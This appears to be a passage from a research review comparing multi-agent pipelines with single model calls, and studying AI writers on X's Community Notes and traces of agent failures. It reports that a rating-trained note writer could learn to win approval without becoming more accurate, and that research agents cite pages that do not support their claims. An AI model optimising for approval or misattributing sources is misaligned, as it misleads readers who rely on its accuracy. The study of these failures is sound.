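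Every system used the same model, tools and checks. An ordinary program passed the steps to one, two, three or five workers, except in one system, where a single agent worked without the program. Santos ran each system five times per case, then repeated the runs after replacing one step's output with a false record in the correct format.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens per case | Accuracy with one false record |
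|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,317 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,590 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,591 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,845 | 31.0% |
| Single agent with about as many tokens as two workers | 76.5% | 13,230 | – |

Two or three workers did best, which the pattern of errors may explain. The single agent's first mistake was usually the choice of country (30 of 49 wrong answers). With five workers, the first mistake was usually in the last step (39 of 46), where the final worker had to reconcile records it had not produced. With two workers, one chose the country and the other did the rest, and no wrong answer started with the choice of country.

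In the equal-budget comparison, the single agent got a longer description of its role, room for rough work and three solved examples. The extra tokens raised its accuracy by only one point, leaving it 6.5 points behind the two workers. The 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 ahead. Under a rule Santos set before seeing the results, a gap this uncertain doesn't count as evidence for splitting the work. He estimates that a conclusive test would need about 90 cases.

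The extra tokens in that test went mostly to a longer prompt. Another part of the study suggests that they are more useful for extra attempts. Santos made the one-worker system lose its first attempt, as if the call had timed out, and the program restarted the whole task. The automatic checks could reject a bad draft and trigger another, and in effect the system made about two additional full attempts. Its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, the highest in the study, using about 2.9 times the tokens. The finding was unplanned and based on 40 cases, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that one worker with good checks and several tries can match a divided team.

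The false records hurt every system, especially those that divided the work. A false record with the right fields and a plausible citation passed the checks, and later workers treated it as settled. The single agent's smaller loss partly reflects the design of the test, because Santos changed the agent's record only after it had finished the other steps. This doesn't affect the comparison among the systems with workers, where the system with one worker lost 31.5 points and those with two, three or five lost 46 to 48.5. In a note pipeline, a similar error would be a research summary that gives a wrong date beside a real link, which the writing call would probably accept.

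### Which tasks gain from more agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader test, with 260 combinations of model, task and design. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program combined their results. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams had agents that messaged each other directly, and hybrid teams had both. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the tasks included financial analysis, web research, planning in a game, office work and software engineering.

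The results varied widely by task. A centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, and a decentralised team did 9.2% better on web research. On planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the fixed budget, since tokens used for coordination are not available for the task. Teams also struggled on tasks with many tools, because each agent had too small a share of the budget to use them well.

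They also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent already got more than about 45% of a task right. Independent teams multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch some mistakes before they reached the final answer. The statistical model behind these findings picked the best design for 87% of the combinations it had not seen but explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing a design for a known kind of task than at predicting how well that design will do.

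Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically. Their main baseline was a vote among five answers from the same model, a stronger baseline than a single call. They compared the systems' costs but did not make them equal. The table shows accuracy and total cost for GPT-5. Of the six frameworks, it includes only the most accurate on each task.

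| Task | One call | Vote of five | Best automatic framework | Expert's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 | – |
| Maths from Humanity's Last Exam | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 | – |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Lite) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 | – |
| Hard research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 | – |
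| Stock-price problems | 48.5%, $147 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 | 96.5%, $555 |

The baseline figures are the best that the team observed, which favours the baselines in close comparisons. Some of the frameworks' costs also come from searching for a design, which a user would pay for only once. Even so, the frameworks did well only on the maths and stock-price problems. The best of them cost about 11 times as much as the vote on the maths and nearly twice as much on the stock-price problems. On BrowseComp-Plus, the closest of these tasks to researching a note, the vote was barely better than a single call, which cost about a fifth as much.

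The internal workings of the frameworks explain some of this. In the DyLAN framework, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously and immediately in more than 90% of cases. Giving the agents expert roles made no useful difference. Four generic assistants scored 54.4% on the science questions, and a team that included specialists in physics, chemistry and biology scored 53.4%. Another framework, AFlow, designed 14 workflows, seven of which simply ran one prompt three times and combined the answers.

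Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote the stock-price problems themselves to suit a team of agents. Each problem gives several companies' prices over 30 days and a list of trades by two to six investors. The answer is the investor who could have reached a profit target on the earliest or latest date. In the expert's design, one model call extracts the names, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, other calls find the relevant prices and calculate which dates qualify. A Python program runs the calculations for different investors in parallel and picks the winner.

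This design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% for about 16% more money than the vote of five. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that teams stop helping above 45%, since both the vote and the single call already scored higher than that. It also shows that a pipeline can win by a very wide margin in a cost-controlled comparison. But the expert knew the structure of every problem in advance and could leave the final comparison to code. No single agent was tested with the same plan and code, so the 39.5-point gain reflects all of these advantages together. It is also unclear whether long contexts were the difficulty. The paper mentions more than 50,000 tokens of price data, but its statistics put the average problem at about 4,300 tokens.

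The gain also depended on the model. The same design raised gpt-oss-120B's score only from 26.1% to 36.1%, and GPT-4o stayed at about 22% because it kept making mistakes in the individual calculations and look-ups.

### Writing tasks

No published experiment seems to have compared a single model call with a pipeline on equal computing budgets, using human judgments of accuracy, for sourced writing such as cited reports or clinical notes. The closest studies differ from this design in various ways.

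*A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents *MedNotes*, a system that turns coded hospital records into clinical notes. One agent drafts a note, others look for errors and omissions, and a program accepts the note, rejects it or sends it back. Revision raised the share of accepted notes from 69.4% to 91.4%, but the revised notes used more computing than the first drafts, and the agents whose comments guided the revisions also decided what passed. *AgenticSum* (2026) compares a plain model with a multi-step system for summarising clinical documents, using the same model, prompts and settings. The full system also does extra work on each summary, because it filters the input and finds and corrects unsupported statements. A model judge scored the results.

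*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) measures false or unsupported content in medical answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4-mini's rate was 15.3% alone, 13.1% as a panel of three and 13.6% as a panel of seven. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the rate rose from 29.7% alone to 32.6% with three agents and 33.6% with seven. Giving one team's final step to a stronger model helped more than adding agents. When a GPT model combined the Llama agents' answers, the contradiction rate fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. A note pipeline with a limited computing budget might therefore do better to use a stronger model for the writing call than to add agents.

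*CuriousTogether* (2026) includes story writing and divides each system's score by the number of tokens it used. By that measure, a single agent was the most efficient on question answering and a team was the most efficient on stories. However, this doesn't show how the systems would compare on an equal budget. A system that scores 60 with 1,000 tokens would rank above one that scores 80 with 2,000, although the first system's score with 2,000 tokens is unknown. The story result also may not apply to explanatory notes, because stories reward variety, which several agents can easily supply, while notes need the right facts.

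The best evidence that structure can matter at similar token use comes from *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), which tested systems based on Llama-3.1-70B on predicting diagnoses from clinical notes. A single agent used about 1,900 tokens per note. Sampling it repeatedly used about 19,000 tokens and barely improved the results, while several structured teams made meaningful gains with 17,000 to 20,000. However, these systems were choosing labels, and agents can vote on a diagnosis much more easily than on a paragraph.

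### What carries over to short notes

Tran and Kiela's result applies best to the part of a note pipeline that comes after the research. In Li and Bakker's chain, the triage call and the writing call receive the same post and the same list of evidence. Merging them would probably lose little accuracy and would remove a possible source of inconsistency. The result is much weaker evidence about the research itself, because Tran and Kiela's models had nothing to search and every system started with the same information.

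Anthropic's instructions support using a single agent for most notes. They specify one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, and two to four sub-agents for direct comparisons. Anthropic added these rules after early versions created as many as 50 sub-agents for simple questions. A post comparing five politicians' voting records might justify sub-agents, since each agent could check one record.

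The expert's stock-price design may carry over to some kinds of post. A general note writer can't know in advance which questions a post will raise, but some misleading posts follow a pattern, such as presenting an old photo as new. For these, a few lines of code could compare the photo's date with the event's. This would work only if the dates were right, and Santos's false records show how badly a pipeline can do when they aren't.

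Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold is harder to apply to notes, because a note has no single accuracy score. In the *GitSearch* evaluation, the single call was nearly always correct but often left out necessary context. If this holds for notes, extra steps are more likely to help by finding missing context than by correcting false statements.

The budget would also need a different measure. Thinking tokens are a reasonable measure when a model answers from memory, but much of a note writer's computing goes on reading web pages. With equal thinking budgets, one system could read two pages and another twenty. The *GitSearch* comparison has this problem too, since its pipeline may have planned better or just read more.

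## AI note writers in use on X

Most of the equal-budget experiments tested systems on questions with known answers. On X, note writers work on new posts, and volunteers who have not signed up for any study judge the notes. This gives researchers far more data than an offline test. But X's rules determine which posts a writer can see, how early it sees them and how many notes it may publish, which affects every comparison between writers.

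### Entry checks, quotas and feeds

Developers connect their systems to Community Notes through the AI Note Writer API, a programming interface that X opened to the first AI writer in September 2025. Each writer needs an X account that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. Its first notes collect no ratings. According to Miller and colleagues, it can publish notes for rating once its 50 most recent ones pass three automatic checks:

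- At least 95% of the notes must have links that open.
- A classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- ClaimOpinion, the small classifier that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion, must score at least 30% of them above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes. No more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

None of these checks tests whether a note is true or whether the page it cites supports it. The link check may also discourage the use of some good sources. Rao and colleagues found that many academic publishers refuse automated requests, so a note that cites one of them would presumably fail the link check.

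Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 published notes. Five failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed but published nothing.

After an AI note writer is admitted, its daily note limit depends on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of its notes that became Rated Helpful minus the number that became Not Helpful, divided by its total notes over a recent period. A writer with 12 Helpful notes and two Not Helpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10%.

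| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The first row shows roughly what an average human writer would get under these rules. Among human notes that have a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. X also cuts a writer's limit to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts were Not Helpful, and to two a day if eight of the last ten were.

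A true note on a divisive post can lower a writer's hit rate, because a note counts in the total once it has ten ratings, even if it never gets a verdict. Since a higher hit rate can lead to a larger quota, writers have a reason to avoid such posts.

X sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how many users seem to want a note. The smallest has about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest has about 24,400 a day, and a post can enter it after one indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether the post is true. The median post is about ten hours old in the smallest feed and three hours old in the largest.

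New writers can use only the smallest feed. To reach the largest feed, a writer needs a good record, including at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days. New writers therefore start late. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

### Li and Bakker's field study

Li and Bakker ran their writer from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It is the chain described earlier, with separate calls for research, triage and writing. Unlike GitSearch, it did not use notes that volunteers had already drafted. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, a number that depended on the researchers' budget for model calls. People wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. The study covers 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters.

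Human notes became Rated Helpful more often than AI notes (18.02% against 13.07%), but they also ended as Not Helpful more often (4.13% against 1.12%).

The AI notes were at a disadvantage to the human notes. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the scoring algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

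Li and Bakker tried several ways of correcting for this.

| Notes compared | AI notes Rated Helpful | Human notes Rated Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes with at least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other on the same post | 21.6% | 22.8% |
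| Rescored using only people who rated every note on the post | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The differences in the last four rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. The gap disappears as the number of ratings rises, which suggests that exposure caused most of it. But requiring a minimum number of ratings can bias the comparison, since notes that X shows to the public probably attract more ratings afterwards. Matching notes by time avoids this bias but leaves only 190 AI notes.

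The last row is the common-rater analysis. For each post, Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people who had rated all its notes, then reran X's scoring algorithm on those 13,721 ratings. Few notes reach the Helpful threshold with so few ratings, so the scores are more informative than the percentages. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to become Rated Helpful.

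### How raters with different politics responded

Li and Bakker's main analysis uses individual ratings, which depend less on how many people saw a note. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were Helpful.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centrist | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

They also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in how generous raters are and how well each note does overall. It estimates that a rater at the exact centre gives an AI note 0.104 more than a human one on X's rating scale from 0 to 1, an advantage of about 10 percentage points. For a rater at position $f$ on X's viewpoint scale, where negative numbers are on the left, the model's estimates give

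$$\text{AI advantage} = 0.104 - 0.087f - 0.190f^2$$

The advantage is 0.10 at $f = -0.5$ but only 0.01 at $f = 0.5$. It reaches zero at about −1.0 on the left and 0.55 on the right, and raters beyond those points are predicted to prefer human notes. When Li and Bakker divided raters into three groups, the estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was about one point, much less than the gap in the table, which doesn't adjust for who rated which notes. The conclusion that AI notes do better across the political spectrum is therefore well supported for the centre and the left, but less so for the right.

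Another comparison uses only people who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. They gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these pairs and rated the AI note higher in 54.4% of the rest. This is probably the fairest summary of the result, since the same person judged both notes. It shows a modest preference for the AI notes.

The AI writer's advantage was largest on health (0.170) and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience (0.145), where good sources are easy to find. On posts about AI-generated content it was 0.031, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Bakker suggest adding a reverse image search or a detector for AI-generated images. The advantage was also smaller on posts with video than on text-only posts.

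### What raters praised and criticised

The table compares the tags that raters attached to AI and human notes on the same posts. The first two rows show shares of favourable ratings, and the other rows show shares of unfavourable ratings. Ratings of Somewhat Helpful count as both.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes | Difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | Yes |
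| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | Yes |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% | Yes |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% | Yes |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | Yes |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | No |
| Irrelevant sources | 15.9% | 15.9% | No |

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and more neutral wording, but there is no sign that they thought the notes were more accurate. Among unfavourable ratings, the "incorrect" tag was about equally common for both kinds of note. Because AI notes got fewer unfavourable ratings, a smaller share of all their raters probably called them incorrect. The tag records a rater's opinion, which nobody checked against the facts.

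"Irrelevant sources", the tag closest to measuring citation support, was equally common on AI and human notes. The AI writer cited more reputable publishers. For example, 7.7% of its notes linked to Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes. People linked to posts on X more than four times as often as the AI writer did, and human notes with such links tended to get better ratings. The linked post was often the original source of the claim or video.

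The clearest weakness was that notes were tagged "not needed". Li and Bakker found that this often happened when the writer took a joke, satire or an opinion literally. It happened even though the chain had two defences against it, the report on commenters' reactions and the instruction to choose no note when unsure.

Li and Bakker developed the chain over about a month by reading its notes and fixing recurring mistakes. They explain why they separated research from writing but did not run a version that combined the two.

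### The Community Writer

The Community Writer is the largest user of the API. X's Community Notes team built it and runs it through several accounts. Miller and colleagues, who are on that team, published its code and measured its performance from 2 to 29 June 2026, pausing updates during the measurement.

```
for each post in the feeds:
    if the post predictor gives a low score: skip it
    drafts = up to 3 from CN Grok and up to 3 from Grok 4.20
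    best   = the top draft from each model, as scored by ClaimOpinion
    submit a draft only if it passes the rejectors
for each submitted note, every 60 seconds:
    if the deletion model expects it to fail: delete it
```

The post predictor is a small neural network that estimates whether a post will ever get a Helpful note. It uses the post's text, its views and reposts, and its author's history with Community Notes. It passes only 17.1% of posts in the largest feed, which saves a lot of work, but it also removes about a quarter of the feed's posts that received a Helpful human note. The feed contained 73.4% of all such posts before filtering and 55.8% afterwards.

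The two writing models are CN Grok, which X trained further on data about which notes people had found helpful, and Grok 4.20, which has a longer prompt instead. Both can search the web and X, look at images and video, and decline to write. Each model in the Community Writer researches, judges and drafts in one call, whereas Li and Bakker's chain separates research from writing. Most of the Community Writer's other steps choose among the results or discard them.

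Four prompts, called rejectors, then look for reasons to discard a note:

- The Helpfulness Rejector runs on a Grok model that X trained to predict whether raters will find a note helpful. It runs five times per note.
- The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, to avoid repeating a mistake. It also runs five times.
- The Screenshot Rejector looks at pictures of the post and of the linked pages. If a note says that a photo comes from an earlier event, the linked page must show exactly the same photo.
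- The Revision Rejector applies only when the Community Writer wants to add a second note to a post, and checks that the new note is a real improvement.

The Screenshot Rejector is the only component whose main purpose is to compare a note with its sources, and it works only on posts with images or video. It would help with posts like those in *XNote*, which pair a real photo with a false story. The post predictor, CN Grok, ClaimOpinion, the Helpfulness Rejector and the deletion model all learn from notes' past ratings, statuses or both, so the pipeline mostly predicts what raters will approve.

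After submission, the deletion model checks the ratings every minute. It can withdraw a note after five ratings, or after three or four if it is very confident that the note will fail. The Community Writer may try again 45 minutes after it first skipped a post, or revise a note after one hour and again after three hours.

The table shows how many posts reached each stage in the smallest and largest feeds. The predictor is switched off for the smallest feed.

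| Stage | Smallest feed | Largest feed |
|---|---|---|
| In the feed | 11,995 | 682,889 |
| Passed the post predictor | 11,995 | 116,649 |
| Received a draft | 6,938 | 76,787 |
| Received a submitted note | 1,969 | 8,981 |
| Received a Helpful note | 206 | 946 |

Across all the feeds and later attempts, it drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted about 40,000 (roughly one in six) and had about 3,600 rated Helpful (roughly one in 11 of those submitted).

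### What the Community Writer's results can show

In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, but received 22% of the ratings. By these figures, its notes became Helpful about 1.6 times as often as everyone else's. It proposed the first note on 60% of the posts that also had a note from another writer, not counting notes it later deleted. Its Helpful notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes.

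Much of this may come from choosing the right posts. The post predictor selects posts that are likely to get a Helpful note no matter who writes it, and the deletion model removes weak notes before they use up many ratings. Neither makes the text of a note more accurate. Miller and colleagues evaluate the predictor and the deletion model separately, but evaluate the writing models and the rejectors only as part of the whole system.

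People and AI writers also seem to cover partly different posts. Of the posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. The authors believe people saw the AI notes on the posts without a human note and felt no need to add their own, but some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer.

The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers probably account for much of the increase, but X also changed its scoring during that year.

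The authors have a clear interest in the result because their team runs the API, sets the quotas, builds the feeds and operates the largest writer. They write that the Community Writer uses only the public API and must meet the same entry and quota rules as other writers. The notes, ratings and code are public, so outsiders can check most of the figures. Outsiders' main criticism has been how far the program now depends on X.

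### Outside analyses of who writes the notes

Notes by AI writers quickly became concentrated in a few accounts. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, November 2025) reported that one AI writer had published 1,143 notes since 1 September, more than any other contributor. Eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator, which attributed their growing power to a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

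A paper by X's team revealed that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes, as DiResta (2026) explains in *Briefing*. In September 2026, X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all Helpful notes.

DiResta also doubts that X's notes are necessarily better than those of its competitors. About 9% of X's notes are rated Helpful when deleted notes are counted, which is similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some of the most prolific human writers. X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while an outsider would have to pay for both. It can also afford to draft notes on a scale that would be expensive for a volunteer. Human raters still decide which notes the public sees, and X now writes more than half of the notes they approve.

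Li and Bakker studied only their own AI writer because they couldn't see how the others worked. They refer to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026) for a descriptive analysis of all the AI writers on X.

The longest independent study with detailed results is *AI Writers on Community Notes* by R Street, a US think tank, which analysed public data from September 2025 to March 2026. In that period, 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total. Of the AI notes, 18.0% reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

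This seems to contradict Li and Bakker, who found that human notes succeeded more often. The main difference is probably the choice of posts. AI writers receive only posts that users have already singled out, which are likely to have an audience, while the human average includes notes on obscure posts that few raters see. On the posts Li and Bakker studied, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice R Street's average for people. Li and Bakker's AI writer succeeded 13.07% of the time, a lower rate than that of the people who wrote on the same posts but higher than the individual rates of 84.7% of human writers across the platform.

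R Street prefers a measure it calls the verdict success rate, the share of Helpful notes among those that reached either Helpful or Not Helpful. The measure is meant to exclude notes that failed only because too few people rated them. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%.

The verdict success rate also leaves out notes that many people rated without reaching agreement. In Li and Bakker's data, 29.4% of the AI notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful and 0.9% were Not Helpful. Their verdict success rate would be 97%, although about 70% of them had no verdict.

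R Street's forecast has a similar weakness. R Street estimates that about 6,200 of 7,040 neglected AI notes would become Helpful if raters got to them. It excluded notes that X's algorithm had blocked as polarising, but assumed that the neglected notes would succeed as often as those that had already received a verdict. Many would probably remain unresolved.

R Street agrees with Li and Bakker about unnecessary notes. Raters attached "not needed" to 50.6% of the Not Helpful ratings on AI notes and 42.4% of those on human notes. In one case, a note correctly placed a public figure at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Assuming 90 seconds per rating, R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes that they marked as unnecessary.

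### Building a writer for an election

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, built her own AI note writer before the US midterms in November 2026. Several models decide which posts need a note, draft the notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*).

Her main technical problem was reaching evidence. Many state and local government sites block automated visitors, and election officials often answer rumours on Facebook or X, where her AI note writer may not be able to read the reply. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts elsewhere. Adding another agent wouldn't give it access to these pages.

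New rumours are harder still. If a video seems to show a poll worker doing something suspicious, someone who was there has to explain what happened, and those people are busy on election day. DiResta points out that such rumours sometimes turn out to be true, so a note writer that treats a lack of evidence as a refutation could be badly wrong. Young's filter against denials was meant to catch the same problem.

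Alex Mahadevan, a journalist who writes about Community Notes, is publishing every step his own AI note writer takes. *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* shows how many posts drop out at each stage, most of them because they fall outside the writer's narrow focus on US politics and elections. This record makes it much easier to find which step caused a mistake than X's public data do, because those data contain only the finished notes.

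Few false election claims on X received notes, despite the new writers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, looked for posts on X with false claims about the midterms. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 93.1% of the false claims carried no Community Note and only 13 posts had one. If both figures count posts, NewsGuard examined about 190.

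This result concerns notes by both people and AI writers. NewsGuard chose the posts, and the report doesn't give the number that had a proposed note raters didn't approve. It therefore can't show whether the failure came from the writing or the rating.

### Why ratings do not measure truth

In June 2026 a false rumour claimed that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes in a ballot count. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes the claim as demonstrably false. People and AI writers submitted about fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters couldn't agree. A true note can therefore fail for political reasons, however well it is written, and the data don't distinguish it from a note that was dull or late.

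Wu and colleagues found that raters often approve notes that the cited sources don't support, so false notes can also get good ratings. X labels AI notes as AI-generated on the rating form, and R Street points out that no one can tell from the public data whether this label changes how people rate the notes.

An inaccurate note can mislead people before raters have finished evaluating it. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note saying that an MSNBC video of a Boston protest was from 2017. The note was wrong, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. A study of only the notes rated Helpful would miss this case.

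A note writer trained on ratings learns the raters' blind spots as well as their good judgment. The Community Writer could therefore become better at getting notes published without becoming more accurate, and none of its published measures would detect this.

An independent check would have experts research for themselves each claim in a random sample of AI notes, including rejected and deleted ones. Li and Bakker, Miller and colleagues, and R Street did not do this. In a 2024 study, medical professionals judged nearly all of a sample of COVID-19 vaccine notes accurate, but that study predates X's admission of AI writers.

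### The comparison that no live study makes

None of these studies compares a pipeline with a single model call. Li and Bakker compare one pipeline with people. Miller and colleagues compare the Community Writer with people and with all other AI writers as a group, without adjusting for differences in cost or feeds. They add that outside writers are hard to separate, because one operator may use several accounts and change a writer's design at any time.

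A fair test would give the same model the same search tools in both designs and assign posts to them at random. Both would submit notes the same length of time after a post appeared, and neither would delete any notes. The API could support this. The Community Writer already submits a second note, by Grok 4.20, on a random 10% of the posts where both of its models write an acceptable note.

The quota makes such a test slow. If one design gets 13% of its notes rated Helpful and another gets 16%, detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,200 notes from each. Li and Bakker published 1,614 in three months. At 50 notes a day, each design would need about six weeks, but a design with a hit rate below about 2% would be limited to five notes a day and would need well over a year. Comparing ratings by people who saw both notes on the same post would take fewer notes, but it would still measure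 only approval.

Miller and colleagues say that they are working on a forum for comparing AI writing techniques directly.

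## Studies of how multi-step systems fail

X's public data can show that a note failed, but seldom which step of the pipeline went wrong. To find that step, researchers read traces, which are full records of what each agent received, did and passed on. Most published traces come from systems that write software or answer research questions, so the findings apply only partly to notes.

### A catalogue of fourteen failures

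Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the best-known catalogue of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using more than 1,600 traces of seven systems that mostly wrote programs or solved mathematics problems. Annotators read about 150 traces without a preset list of failure types, described each problem they saw, and grouped the descriptions until further traces added nothing new. To test the definitions, three annotators separately labelled the same 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled the full collection, so the shares below depend on its labels.

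| Group | Failure types, with each one's share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Design of the system (44.2%) | Repeating a finished step 15.7%, not recognising when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task's requirements 11.8%, losing earlier conversation 2.8%, stepping outside a role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, not asking for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, withholding information 0.9% |
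| Verification (23.5%) | Checking wrongly 9.1%, checking partly or not at all 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

The two largest problems in the first group, repeating finished steps and failing to stop when the work is done, are specific to open-ended systems. A fixed chain like Li and Bakker's can't have either problem because a program sets the order of its steps.

Lost conversation and withheld information together make up under 4% of the annotated failures, but this probably understates how much information is lost in handoffs. An annotator can spot a missing fact only if the trace shows that one agent had it and another needed it. Experiments in which the researchers know exactly what each agent needs find much larger losses.

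Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. The original version solved 25.0% of a small set of programming tasks. It solved 34.4% with clearer role descriptions, and 40.6% with a redesigned workflow that checked the program against the user's overall goal. These gains could be due to chance, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks after either change.

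Some failures come simply from output in the wrong format. In *MASLab* (2025), this caused 53% of failures on one test and 57% on another when a system called AgentVerse ran on a small model. Current models probably follow formats much better, and ordinary code can catch most of these errors.

Finding the step that caused a failure is harder than noticing the failure. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), even leading models did very badly on Who&When, a benchmark built to test this.

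### Traces of research agents

Deep research involves searching, weighing sources and settling on an answer, so it is much closer to note writing than programming is. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 465 research questions through three models in two agent frameworks, producing 2,790 traces. They divided each trace into spans, stretches of work with a single aim. Two models flagged possible errors, and two human experts then checked each one against the trace. A span counted as an error only if the agent committed to a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer. Failed searches and guesses that the agent later dropped did not count.

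At least one error appeared in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of the runs that ended in a right one. In one successful run, the agent named the correct essay about the Crimean War although its evidence didn't establish the link. Similarly, a note can be true even though its sources don't support it. Studies that cover only incorrect runs, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does by design, can't find such cases.

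The error rate was 2.9% for spans spent on retrieval, 60.5% for those in which the agent chose between candidates, and 51.8% for those in which it wrote the final answer. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of an error, since a fruitless search doesn't count as one and a choice is almost by nature a commitment. Poor retrieval can still lead to errors, because an agent that never finds the right page may make its mistake only when it chooses among the wrong ones. The figures suggest placing a checker directly after the pipeline settles on an explanation, before it writes the draft.

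Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six research products on 100 tasks picked to provoke errors, so the error rates are higher than ordinary use would produce. Depending on the product, 10% to 15% of claims had no support in anything the product had retrieved. For another 7% to 21%, a retrieved page supported the claim but the cited page didn't. A pipeline can fix this second kind of error without a new search.

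The products also relied too heavily on evidence from their early searches and used far less from later ones, even when the later evidence was more relevant to the question. A product with this flaw could leave the only good page out of a note because it found that page last.

To test abstention, Zhan and colleagues altered the question in 25 of the tasks so that it had no answer. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either run was right. Gemini's product never identified an unanswerable question. Salesforce's identified 80% of them but answered none of the 25 solvable questions correctly. OpenAI's scored 28% on both kinds. The products differed mostly in how readily they declined to answer, and none distinguished the two kinds of question well. These are 2025 products, so the scores are out of date.

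### Details lost between steps

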